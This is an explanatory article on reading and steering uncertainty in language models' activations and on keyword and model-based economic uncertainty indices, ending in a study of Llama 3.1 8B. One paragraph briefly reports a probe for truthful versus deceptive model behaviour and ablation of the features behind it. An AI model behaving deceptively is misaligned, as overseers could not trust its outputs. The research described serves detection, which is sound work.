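# Internal measures of uncertainty in language models: whether they can be read as numbers and used to change what a model writes

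## Three kinds of uncertainty and how a model's internal state is read and edited

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. Researchers can use these lists to compute a single number that rises with uncertainty, and they can edit the lists while the model is running to change its output. How well does that number measure uncertainty, and how reliably does editing the activations change what the model judges, decides and writes?

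Whether uncertainty can be read as a number, and whether it can be used to change what a model writes, depends on which kind of uncertainty is meant. *Described uncertainty* is how unpredictable the situation discussed in a text is, such as a company's future sales. *The model's own uncertainty* is how unsettled the model is about its answer, or how likely that answer is to be wrong. *Expressed uncertainty* is the hedging, ranges or stated confidence in what the model writes. A model can be sure that a company's outlook is unclear and say so in confident prose, in which case only the described uncertainty is high. A model may also split its probability almost evenly between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, then write "Sydney" without a qualifier. Its own uncertainty is then high, although it expresses none and the capital is a settled fact.

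An *uncertainty index* is a single number per text or per answer that should rise with uncertainty. This definition requires only that the more uncertain text get the higher number, but many uses require more. An economist who regresses a firm's investment on the index needs a step from 2 to 3 to mean the same increase in uncertainty as a step from 6 to 7. Calling one text twice as uncertain as another also requires a true zero, a value that means no uncertainty. A number computed from a model's activations has no obvious zero, unlike a count of words such as "risk". An index also has to be comparable between texts, so that a two-line statement from a bank and a forty-page report from a mining company get the same value when they are equally uncertain.

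### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is usually called the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer it encodes little more than which token is at that position, and later layers add more information.

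Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (often "MLP") then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer's work as

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

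where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition. It follows that the state at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into *next-token probabilities*, which sum to 1. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

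These probabilities give a measure of the model's own uncertainty. *Predictive entropy*, H = −Σ p log p (*Probabilities Are All You Need*, 2025), is low when the probability is concentrated on few outputs and high when many are similarly likely. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of one bit, while two at 99% and 1% give 0.08 bits. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities mix variation in wording with real doubt, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different tokens with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy* addresses this by grouping answers by meaning. The researcher samples several answers, puts two in the same group when each implies the other, and computes the entropy over the groups.

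What a model states about its confidence is a separate kind of uncertainty, called expressed uncertainty. For a single answer, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between an estimate based on token probabilities, a number the model gives on request, and hedges such as "probably" or "might". The first relates to the model's own uncertainty, and the other two are expressed uncertainty. A model generates "90%" by the same next-token procedure as any other text, and nothing in that procedure forces the number to agree with the probabilities behind the answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats the printed number as a separate channel.

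### Reading and editing along a direction

A vector of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is another vector of the same length, along which some property appears to vary. The linear representation hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it, holds that a direction can represent a concept. Under this hypothesis, projecting an activation onto the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation influences the model's behaviour to match. They report support for a weak version, that some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence against the strong version, that all do. Only experiments can show whether uncertainty is one of the concepts that work this way.

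*Projection* is the dot product of an activation h with a direction d:

h·d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

The simplest way to find d is the *difference of means*. One collects activations from texts of two classes, averages each class and subtracts:

d = mean(h, uncertain texts) − mean(h, certain texts)

A *linear probe* finds a direction by training a small classifier, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p predicts the labels. The weights w give the direction, which often differs from the difference of means because training favors whatever separates the classes.

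In both cases, the labels determine which kind of uncertainty the direction might represent. Labels for how unsettled a firm's prospects are give a candidate direction for described uncertainty, labels for right and wrong answers give one for the model's own uncertainty, and labels for hedged and plain sentences give one for expressed uncertainty. All three are called an "uncertainty direction", so readers can check the labels to see which kind is meant.

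*Steering* uses the direction for writing:

h′ = h + αd

where α is the steering strength. A much-used recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition, which *TRACESTEER* (2026) uses as a baseline. It averages the activation differences between positive and negative examples and adds the result at one selected layer, with a coefficient that stays fixed for all inputs and all steps of generation. *Ablation* takes something away to see what the model loses. For a direction of length 1 the formula is

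h′ = h − (h·d)d

which leaves an activation with no component along d. Researchers also ablate whole components, such as an attention head, by setting their output to zero or to its average.

*Activation patching* needs no direction. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), a model responds to a statement (the clean run) and to a reworded version of it (the corrupt run). The experimenters copy one activation across,

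h_ℓ(corrupt run) ← h_ℓ(clean run)

and check whether that alone restores the clean response. By repeating this for the output of each layer, of its attention part and of its feed-forward part, they find the places that carry the relevant information.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. Two texts about settled situations give (1, 0) and (1, 2), and two about unsettled ones give (3, 6) and (5, 4). The averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5), so the difference of means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

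The settled texts have projections of 0.6 and 2.2, and the unsettled texts have projections of 6.6 and 6.2. The class averages are 1.4 and 6.4, so a natural decision boundary is their midpoint, 3.9. A new text with activation (2, 2) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8, which is below 3.9, so it counts as settled.

Steering with α = 2 moves the activation to (2 + 1.2, 2 + 1.6) = (3.2, 3.6). The projection is now 4.8 and the activation has crossed the boundary. Ablation would instead move it to (0.32, −0.24), whose projection is 0.

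Steering by α along a direction of length 1 always raises the projection by exactly α, so a higher reading immediately after steering is guaranteed. To find out whether steering affected what the model writes, an experimenter has to look at the output, which changes only if later layers respond to the edit. The zero point of the projection is arbitrary. If every activation were larger by 10 in its first entry, every projection would rise by 6, while the direction, the order of the texts and the distances between them would stay the same. The averages 1.4 and 6.4 would become 7.4 and 12.4, and the unsettled texts' average would fall from about four and a half times the settled texts' average to less than twice it. Ratios of projections are therefore meaningful only if the zero has been fixed by other means. A projection of 0 also doesn't mean certainty, since the ablated activation has a lower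 reading than either of the settled texts and corresponds to no text in the example.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reads a single uncertainty estimate from the hidden state at the marker that ends a model's reasoning. It also scores every token of the reasoning along four directions for different categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity. The token scores show which categories are present and how the mix changes, but the mix does not show how much uncertainty there is. The paper tests whether the directions play a causal role by steering the model along one category at a time.

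### Four places to look, and what to check the number against

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for estimating a model's uncertainty by where in the computation they measure it. The innermost place is the component updates, which are what each attention head and feed-forward network adds to the residual stream. The hidden states, which are the running sums of those updates, come next, followed by the token probabilities and then the meanings of the answers.

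Each step outward permanently discards information. One can't tell from the sum what each component contributed. The step to token probabilities includes a normalisation that removes the length of the hidden vector, so doubling the vector doesn't change the prediction. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. In principle, one can therefore compute from an inner reading anything one can compute from an outer one, but not vice versa.

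Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions for a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so the spread of meanings is low, yet the hidden state lies near the direction for uncertainty. On an opinion question, all the answers take the same stance, but the token probabilities are spread over many phrasings. A researcher would miss the first case by looking only at meanings and would raise a false alarm over the second by looking only at tokens.

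Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictive state. Uncertainty in this sense has no ground truth, so a score for it has to be tested against a stand-in that can be checked. Of the 159 papers in their survey, 146 use correctness, so a good score is one that is high when the answer is wrong. Other stand-ins are whether the supplied context supports the answer, whether the question has a valid answer, and whether two of the model's own signals agree. Correctness is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know which answers to trust, but it is an imperfect stand-in for the model's own uncertainty because it counts a lucky guess as certainty and a firmly held error as doubt. It doesn't work for described uncertainty, because an answer such as "The outlook is unclear" may be correct.

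The most common measure of how well a score tracks its stand-in is *AUROC*, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the two-dimensional example, every unsettled text scores above every settled one, so AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 1 if the fifth text, with its projection of 2.8, were actually unsettled. That text would score above the settled texts, at 0.6 and 2.2, even though the boundary at 3.9 would put it on the wrong side.

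Liang and colleagues used it to test whether the inner places carry more signal in practice. They gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, which call for short written answers, and MMLU, which is multiple-choice. For every question they took the model's most likely answer and 20 sampled ones, and trained probes to predict whether the most likely answer was wrong. The probe for meanings used only features of the grouped answers, and each probe further in added its own features to those of the probes outside it. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was as follows:

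| Innermost reading the probe may use | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

The order is roughly as predicted, and the gains are small. Access to the hidden states and token probabilities adds about 0.04 on the two open-ended collections for this model, less than 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and almost nothing on multiple choice. Each row adds features to those in the row before, so the figures don't show how well a hidden state would do alone, without the 20 samples. But hidden states help most on confident errors, which are the hardest to spot from the output.

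AUROC leaves the size of the numbers out of account, and *calibration* is about exactly that. A score is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of all the answers marked 80% likely to be right, 80% are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

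If a model marks 100 answers at 80% and gets 60 of them right, that bin has a gap of 0.20. A score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. Liang and colleagues note that a score that gives every answer the model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero but is useless for telling answers apart. They complain that papers often report ranking results as if they were calibration, and 81 of the 146 papers on correctness report only ranking measures. Raw projections, such as 2.8, are not probabilities. We can compute their AUROC, but we can't measure their calibration until we fit a rule that converts them to probabilities.

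### What reading and editing can establish

Suppose a probe predicts uncertainty from layer 17 with high accuracy. By the standards of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), this shows that uncertainty can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes uncertainty or that the model uses the information. The paper's example is refusal, where a model declines a request. Activations may predict refusal well because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both. An intervention can rule this out. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal on the prompts and at the strengths tested. By the paper's standards, that result would still not show that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

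The distinction matters in practice because information can be readable from a model's activations without having much effect on its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports on a probe for truthful and deceptive behaviour in a fact-checking task. The experimenters broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses an activation as a sum of a few out of many learned directions, called features. They ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by their influence on the model's output. Ablating the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more than ablating the same number that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features the probe relied on seem to have had little effect on the output.

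Probing and patching can point to different layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the positions that showed the objects, but patching those positions did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, although probes found little about the count. A researcher using only a probe would therefore have picked the wrong layer to edit. Patching alone would not have shown whether the middle layers carried the count itself or some intermediate signal.

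Using both methods closes that gap but doesn't establish what the direction represents. Joshi and colleagues observe that if the available texts always change in sentiment and topic together, no analysis of them can recover sentiment and topic separately. Suppose, similarly, that every training text about an uncertain outcome is also gloomy. The direction will then separate uncertain texts from settled ones, and steering along it may well make the model's forecasts more cautious, whether it represents uncertainty or bad news. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs texts about cheerful situations with uncertain outcomes and about disasters that are certain to happen.

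## Measuring uncertainty by counting words

Economists began measuring the uncertainty described in texts long before they had language models, and they usually do it by counting words. They choose words that people tend to use when writing about unsettled matters, and a program counts how often those words occur. The program treats each text as a *bag of words*, ignoring word order and context.

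The best-known index built with this method is the Economic Policy Uncertainty index. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) presents it as a monthly measure of uncertainty about who will make economic policy, what they will do and when, and what effects their actions will have. Bloomberg and Reuters carry the index, and many economists use it to study investment, hiring and share prices.

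### Building the Economic Policy Uncertainty index

The American version starts from the archives of ten large newspapers, from January 1985 onwards. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three groups:

- "economic" or "economy"
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Close variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count. The terms can be anywhere in the article, and an article that mentions uncertainty thirty times counts the same as one that mentions it once.

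Newspapers publish more in some months than in others, so Baker and colleagues divide the matching articles by all articles in the same newspaper and month. For newspaper i in month t this gives a share, X_it. They divide each newspaper's series by its own standard deviation over 1985–2009, σ_i, so that a paper with wild swings doesn't dominate the rest. Then they average over the ten papers and rescale:

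Z_t = (1/10) Σ X_it / σ_i

EPU_t = 100 · Z_t / M

where M is the mean of Z_t over 1985–2009. The index therefore averages 100 over those years.

Suppose there were only two newspapers. The first prints 4,000 articles in a month, of which 8 match, a share of 0.2%. Dividing by its standard deviation of 0.1% gives 2.0. The second has 12 matches in 3,000 articles, a share of 0.4%, and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.25% gives 1.6. The average is 1.8. If M is 1.5, the index for that month is 120. An earlier draft, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2013), added the newspapers' values instead of averaging them. With the same ten newspapers every month, this doesn't change the index, because the final rescaling cancels the factor of ten.

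The index measures how much newspapers cover a topic, but political drama alone doesn't raise it. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the American government shutdowns of 1995–96, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index has no large spike for those months.

### Word lists for company reports and earnings calls

A word that sounds alarming in ordinary English may be routine in finance, as "liability" is on a company's balance sheet. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists made for finance and showed that they work better than general-purpose lists on the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. One list covers uncertainty and includes "approximate", "contingency", "depend" and "fluctuate".

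*Firm-Level Political Risk* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2019) applies the count to earnings calls, the quarterly conferences in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. It counts two-word phrases typical of political writing that occur within ten words of a synonym for risk or uncertainty, weights each phrase by how typical of politics it is, and divides the total by the length of the transcript. The result is roughly the share of the call that deals with political risk. Leaving out the political phrases gives a general count of risk synonyms.

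Unlike newspapers, call transcripts give a separate number for each firm and quarter. Hassan and colleagues used 175,797 transcripts from 2002 to 2016. They checked that high-scoring calls contain long discussions of political risk, and found that firms with high scores cut back hiring and investment, and lobby and donate to politicians. They used the same method to measure whether the political news was good or bad on average. They needed this second measure because counting risk words does not separate bad news from uncertain news.

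### Two sentences about tariffs

Wang, Pérez and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models* with two sentences: "We expect a 10% drop in sales due to tariffs" and "Sales could drop 5%–30% depending on how tariffs develop". Both are bad news, but only the second is uncertain.

Let X be the change in sales. The *level* is the expected value, E[X]. The *spread*, which is what uncertainty means here, is the variance, E[(X − E[X])²], or its square root, the standard deviation. The first sentence gives a level of −10% and no range. If every value in the second sentence's range is equally likely, the level is −17.5% and the standard deviation is 25/√12, or about 7.2 percentage points.

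Wang and colleagues print a list of 40 risk synonyms that Hassan and others used in 2024 to study Brexit. The following table shows the list applied to the two tariff sentences and some others.

| Statement | Words on the list | Score | Is the outcome uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| We expect a 10% drop in sales due to tariffs | none | 0 | no |
| Sales could drop 5%–30% depending on how tariffs develop | none | 0 | yes |
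| Sales could drop 17%–18% depending on how tariffs develop | none | 0 | hardly |
| The outlook for sales is no longer uncertain | "uncertain" | 1 | no |
| The threat is now a fact, and we will close all our shops in May | "threat" | 1 | no |
| Analysts call our outlook "risky", but customers have signed for every unit | "risky" | 1 | no |

The two original sentences tie at zero. (A carelessly written program would give the second a point, because the list has "pending" and "depending" contains it. The program would then be right by accident.)

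A longer list helps only a little. Loughran and McDonald's list includes "depend", so it distinguishes the first sentence from the second, but not the second from the third. Those two have exactly the same words, although the standard deviation falls from 7.2 points to 0.3. The spread depends on the difference between two numbers, which counting words doesn't measure.

The last three rows are false alarms. The word "uncertain" still counts when it is negated, though its meaning is reversed. "Threat", like "fear" and "danger" (also on the list), often appears in bad news whether or not anything is uncertain. In the last row, the speaker quotes someone else's doubt to reject it.

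In real earnings calls, words on the list sometimes appear in phrases that express certainty. In one excerpt from Wang and colleagues' sample, the management of the freelancing platform Upwork said "There's no doubt that AI is reshaping how work gets done". The excerpt is labeled low uncertainty, but "doubt" is on the list. In another, a nervous answer from the chip maker TSMC about demand for AI includes "You bet", and "bet" is on the list in the sense of a wager. This excerpt is labeled high uncertainty, so the count matches the label only by coincidence. On the two sets of statements that Wang and colleagues wrote for their experiment, a classifier that used only the listed words was right 69% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

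### Why totals can be useful when single texts are misread

The Economic Policy Uncertainty index doesn't need to get each article right. Say the keyword rule finds a fraction r of the relevant articles and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others. If π is the true share of relevant articles, the share it flags is

r·π + f·(1 − π) = f + (r − f)·π

This rises with π as long as r is greater than f. With r = 0.45 and f = 0.05, the rule flags 9% of articles in a month when 10% are relevant, and 13% in a month when 20% are. The index moves in the right direction, but it rises by only 44% when the share of relevant articles doubles. A count has a natural zero, as the previous section noted, but that zero marks the absence of the counted words rather than of relevant articles. In a month with no relevant articles, this rule would still flag 5%.

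The argument depends on r and f staying the same. Random misreadings average out over thousands of articles, and a steady bias only shifts and stretches the scale. The argument is weaker if the errors change with events, for example if journalists start to use "uncertain" more loosely in a recession.

Baker and colleagues checked their keyword index against human readers. They trained students with a 65-page guide and had them decide whether each of 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012 discussed economic policy uncertainty. They also used these labels to choose the policy words, trying about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidate terms and keeping the one with the lowest sum of false-positive and false-negative rates. An index built from the students' labels has a correlation with the keyword index of 0.86 by quarter from 1985 to 2012, and of 0.93 by year from 1900 to 2010. The difference between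 the two quarterly series had almost no correlation with economic growth (−0.02). Only 5% of the articles that the students marked as relevant were mainly about *falling* uncertainty, so the "no longer uncertain" problem exists in newspapers but is small.

The 0.86 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. First, the students read only articles that already contained the economy and uncertainty words. Baker and colleagues had a good reason for this, since just 0.5% of all articles do, but it means the audit tests only the policy words and can't be used to estimate how many articles describe uncertainty in other terms. Second, to turn the audit sample into an index, the researchers multiplied both series by the share of all articles with economy and uncertainty words, and two series with a common factor tend to move together. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*,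 built both series from the audited articles alone and got a correlation of only 0.33 for the same years. Much of the original agreement probably came from the common factor.

More reassuringly, the index has a correlation of 0.58 with the VIX, which doesn't depend on newspapers. It measures how much volatility option prices imply for American shares over the next 30 days. When Baker and colleagues replaced the policy words with "stock market" and similar terms, the correlation rose to 0.73, as we would expect if the words identify what the uncertainty is about. Indexes built separately from left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers are also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.92.

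The policy index is most strongly linked to company behaviour at firms that sell to the government, as one would expect. The VIX explains share-price volatility better for the average firm, but the policy index adds explanatory power for these firms. At a firm that gets half its revenue from the government, a 1% rise in the index goes with 0.11% more volatility. The index rose by 135% from 2006 to 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the government, a rise of that size is associated with an estimated drop of 0.68 percentage points in the investment rate, about a sixth of the usual rate. Baker and colleagues don't insist that uncertainty caused the drop, since policy also responds to the economy.

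### Replacing the count with a model's verdict

Hartley tested how much a language model could improve on the keywords. Removing duplicates and articles without readable text left 10,393 articles from the students' audit. Hartley used 70% to train the models, 20% to tune them and the remaining 1,040 to test them. The models were BERT, Longformer and Llama 3.1 8B, which is by far the largest. Hartley used them as classifiers instead of asking them questions. Each model turns an article into a vector C, and a small added part, the classification head, converts C into a probability, p = σ(w·C + b), as a linear probe does. In Hartley's main experiments, however, training changes the model as well as the head.

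The keyword rule finds 45% of the articles that the students had marked as relevant, and the best model finds 82%. Models given only headlines do about as well as the keyword rule on whole articles. The students had also noted how sure they were of each label. The keyword rule misclassifies about 40% of articles whether the students were sure or not, while Longformer's error rate is 37% on the articles they were unsure about and 18% on the rest. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from the texts themselves. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith and O'Connor, 2020) had already traced some of the disagreement between annotators to ambiguous language.

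The index improves too. Hartley trained models on articles up to 2005, then compared their indices for 2006 to 2012 with one made from the students' labels. The keyword index correlated with the students' index at 0.24. Longformer's index correlated with it at 0.70 when Hartley counted the articles above a threshold and at 0.78 when Hartley added up the probabilities.

A more accurate index may not reproduce earlier economic results. Hartley tested the language-model indices on a known finding, that share prices tend to fall in months when policy uncertainty rises. Baker and colleagues' index shows this effect for 1900 to 1950 (a coefficient of −0.033), but it disappears with the language-model indices (−0.004). Hartley then used a separate model for financial sentiment to sort the flagged articles by tone, and more than 80% were neutral. An index of only the negative articles restored the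 effect (−0.029), but it faded again when Hartley raised the threshold for what counts as policy uncertainty, as articles about war and foreign affairs dropped out.

The likely explanation is that the keyword index measured both uncertainty and alarm, and that share prices respond to the alarm. If so, an index that economists have used for years also confuses uncertain texts with gloomy ones. The two indices come from different newspaper archives, which may explain some of the difference, but hardly explains why the effect returns when only negative articles are counted. Keith and O'Connor had also found that keyword and classifier indices correlate poorly, and saw this as a problem for the index's validity.

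Audrino, Gentner and Stalder (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty*, used language models to build separate indices from newspapers for geopolitical risk, economic policy, monetary policy and financial markets. Sudden changes in these indices are more strongly linked to macroeconomic variables than changes in conventional indices are. These links make the new indices useful for forecasting, but they are weak evidence that the indices measure uncertainty better. An index that picked up bad news along with uncertainty would also be strongly linked to the economy, and one such link disappeared when Hartley used a better classifier.

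A model's probability is also easy to misread. Hartley's p is the model's estimate of how likely a student is to say "yes, this is about policy uncertainty". An article that unmistakably describes a small uncertainty should get a p close to 1, so p doesn't measure how much uncertainty there is. A researcher could instead ask a model to rate the amount of uncertainty from 1 to 10, but Licht, Sarkar and colleagues warn in *Measuring scalar constructs in social science with LLMs* that language models treat numerical outputs in idiosyncratic ways.

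### The case for counting

Despite these results, people still count words because a count is easy to check. Anyone can open a flagged article and see which words caused it to be flagged, and can find out what each word contributes by leaving it out. When Baker and colleagues dropped their six policy terms one at a time, the index hardly changed. Researchers who steer language models count hedges in the output for much the same reason.

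Counts are also stable, because the same rule always gives the same number for the same text. In *Knowing Your Uncertainty*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that language models are trained opaquely and usually have randomness built into their answers, which makes them awkward to use in science. A fixed classifier such as Hartley's avoids the randomness. Counting also takes few resources, which is why Baker and colleagues could produce a daily index from about 1,500 newspapers and monthly indices for twelve countries.

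The counting rule stays the same while the language changes, so Baker and colleagues had to add words such as "commerce", "tariff" and "war" for their index back to 1900. Kaveh-Yazdy and Zarifzadeh (2021), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty Using an Unsupervised Word Embedding-based Method*, object that the results depend on the choice of keywords and are hard to reproduce in other countries. For Persian news, they used a program to find words whose vectors lie close to those for "economy", "policy" and "uncertainty". Old newspapers are also hard to search by keyword because scanning garbles the spelling. In a digitised archive of about 360 million articles, the keywords matched 0.003%, while Hartley's model flagged between 1% and 3%.

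Perhaps the best argument for counting is that it avoids *leakage*, where a model's answer draws on knowledge that isn't in the text. A model whose training data include the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 may rate an article from August 2008 as more uncertain than its readers found it at the time. *GPT as a measurement tool* requires a good measurement to come from the content itself, not from memorised facts or cues that happen to go with the label. Hartley's split by date keeps later labels out of the training, but all three models date from 2018 or after, so the text they were first trained on may well describe what happened next. A program that looks for "uncertain" doesn't draw on later events, but the people who choose its words can, and Baker and colleagues chose theirs with access to articles up to 2012.

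### A count, a verdict and a reading

The earlier sentence about a drop of 5% to 30% contains no words from the risk-word list, so its count is 0. A language model asked to choose between "high" and "low" uncertainty would probably answer "high". A researcher could also ignore the answer and project the model's activation at the end of the sentence onto a direction, which might give 2.8. These are three different measurements. The count depends only on the words, the answer on everything the model computes before giving it, and the projection on one layer, one position and one choice of direction.

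A good verdict doesn't show that the model contains a single index of uncertainty, except in a trivial sense. Hartley's p depends on the article only through w·C, which is a projection, and the difference between a model's scores for the words "high" and "low" is likewise a projection of its final vector. So there is always one direction at the end, whatever came before it. Earlier on, the model might use separate cues for wide ranges, hedges and conditions like "depending on how tariffs develop", and combine them only when it answers.

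Hartley's results hint that the verdict can be more accurate than the reading. When Hartley left Longformer unchanged and trained only the head, the AUROC for articles of up to 2,048 tokens fell from 0.85 to 0.68. The accurate verdict thus depended on changing the model, and the original vector gave a much poorer reading. Hartley tested only one small model and one vector per article, so a better direction may exist at another layer or position. To find it, a researcher has to look inside the network before the answer forms and test whether the same direction works for ranges, hedges and conditions.

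## An experiment on economic uncertainty in earnings-call statements

Wang and colleagues, who wrote the two sentences about tariffs, looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They wanted to know whether the model labels a company's statement as highly uncertain using something like a single internal variable for uncertainty, or using loose verbal cues that tend to accompany the label. They conclude that the model has a single direction for uncertainty, and that adding it to the activations changes both the label and a small investment decision. The labels concern the situations in the statements, so the experiment is about uncertainty described in the text, not the model's doubt about its own label.

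### Two sets of statements

Real earnings calls are long and often give mixed signals, so Wang and colleagues used pairs of short artificial statements. The two statements in each pair share a topic, but one describes an outcome that nobody can predict with reasonable confidence, while the other makes clear whether the outcome will be good or bad. There are two sets of 200 pairs. In each set, they used 100 pairs to find the direction and the other 100 to test it.

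A program assembled the first set of statements from 20 topics, 9 framing phrases, 5 clauses for high uncertainty and 5 for low. In one HIGH statement, GDP growth faces "dozens of moving pieces". In a LOW one, it "has been hard-coded into the implementation phase". People don't talk like that on earnings calls. Two of the framings usefully put phrases from the HIGH clauses, "chaotic interplay" and "moving pieces", in front of both HIGH and LOW statements, so the label can't be inferred from those phrases alone.

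Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the second set, which reads more like real calls. Its instructions included a definition of uncertainty as spread, a warning not to confuse it with sentiment, and four pairs of excerpts from real calls. One LOW excerpt is bad news from the education company Chegg, which reports falling traffic and expects to miss its 2025 goals. Claude also had to vary how the statements convey uncertainty, using wide ranges, conditions, hedges, conflicting signals and open-ended timelines. In a pair about memory chips, the HIGH statement puts the recovery anywhere from the third quarter to the first quarter of next year, and the LOW one forecasts 22% revenue growth.

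The LOW statement in that pair also reports better news. Wang and colleagues carefully define the difference between tone and uncertainty, but they don't report how tone is distributed across the 200 pairs. If the LOW statements are more positive on average, the direction will partly reflect tone.

The test half is also a weaker check for the first set than for the second. The first set has only five clauses per class, so the 100 training pairs almost certainly contain every clause in the test pairs, and only the combinations of clause, topic and framing are new.

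### What the word-list baseline can show

Four models labeled the statements after reading the definition and four worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 99.5% of the templated statements and 98.0% of the natural ones, while Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B made no mistakes. The classifier limited to the 40 risk synonyms was right on only 69% and 56%. Wang and colleagues infer that the models use much more of the context than keyword frequency.

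That may well be true, but the baseline is too weak to show it. Only two of the five HIGH clauses contain a word from the list ("unknown" and "unpredictability"), and none of the LOW clauses does. If the program used the clauses equally often, the best possible rule is to answer HIGH when a listed word occurs and LOW otherwise. This rule gets every LOW statement right and 40% of the HIGH ones:

(100% + 40%) / 2 = 70%

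The classifier's 69% is therefore about as good as this list allows. A count of *all* words would probably reach 100% on the templated set, even though it ignores meaning, because "unquantifiable" occurs only in HIGH clauses and "immutable" and "deterministic" only in LOW ones. Wang and colleagues tried only the short list, so we don't know how well a full count would do on the natural statements.

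They also estimated which words in the input pushed Llama-3.3-70B towards each label. Of the 100 most important words, only "pending" and "unpredictable" are on the synonym list. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model attends to concrete details of the calls and to current events. Words such as "hyperscaler", "resin" and "copper" fit that interpretation, but "respond" and "definition" are also among the 100 and come from the instructions, and "definition" appears among the words favoring both HIGH and LOW. The analysis therefore gives good reason to think that the listed synonyms don't drive the labels, but it reveals little about which words do.

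### The period at layer 12

To find where the relevant information sits, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. The prompt contains the definition, some worked examples and the test statement, then asks for the word HIGH or LOW. In the clean run the test statement is the uncertain one of a pair, and in the corrupt run it is the certain one. The experimenters patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time, and recorded

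Δ = P(HIGH) − P(LOW)

for the next token. A large Δ means that the copied vector was enough to turn the answer around. They did this at all 32 layers, for the last 20 tokens of the statement and for the rest of the prompt after it, and averaged over 100 pairs.

Within the statement, the period at the end had the largest effect, at layer 12. From about the same layer on, copying the vector at the last position of the prompt restored nearly the whole difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the uncertainty signal at the period and then passes it to the position where it answers. The effect was weaker for the natural statements, but the pattern was cleaner, because none of the 20 tokens before the period had a noticeable effect. In the templated set, a few earlier tokens mattered in the early layers, as expected given such loaded wording.

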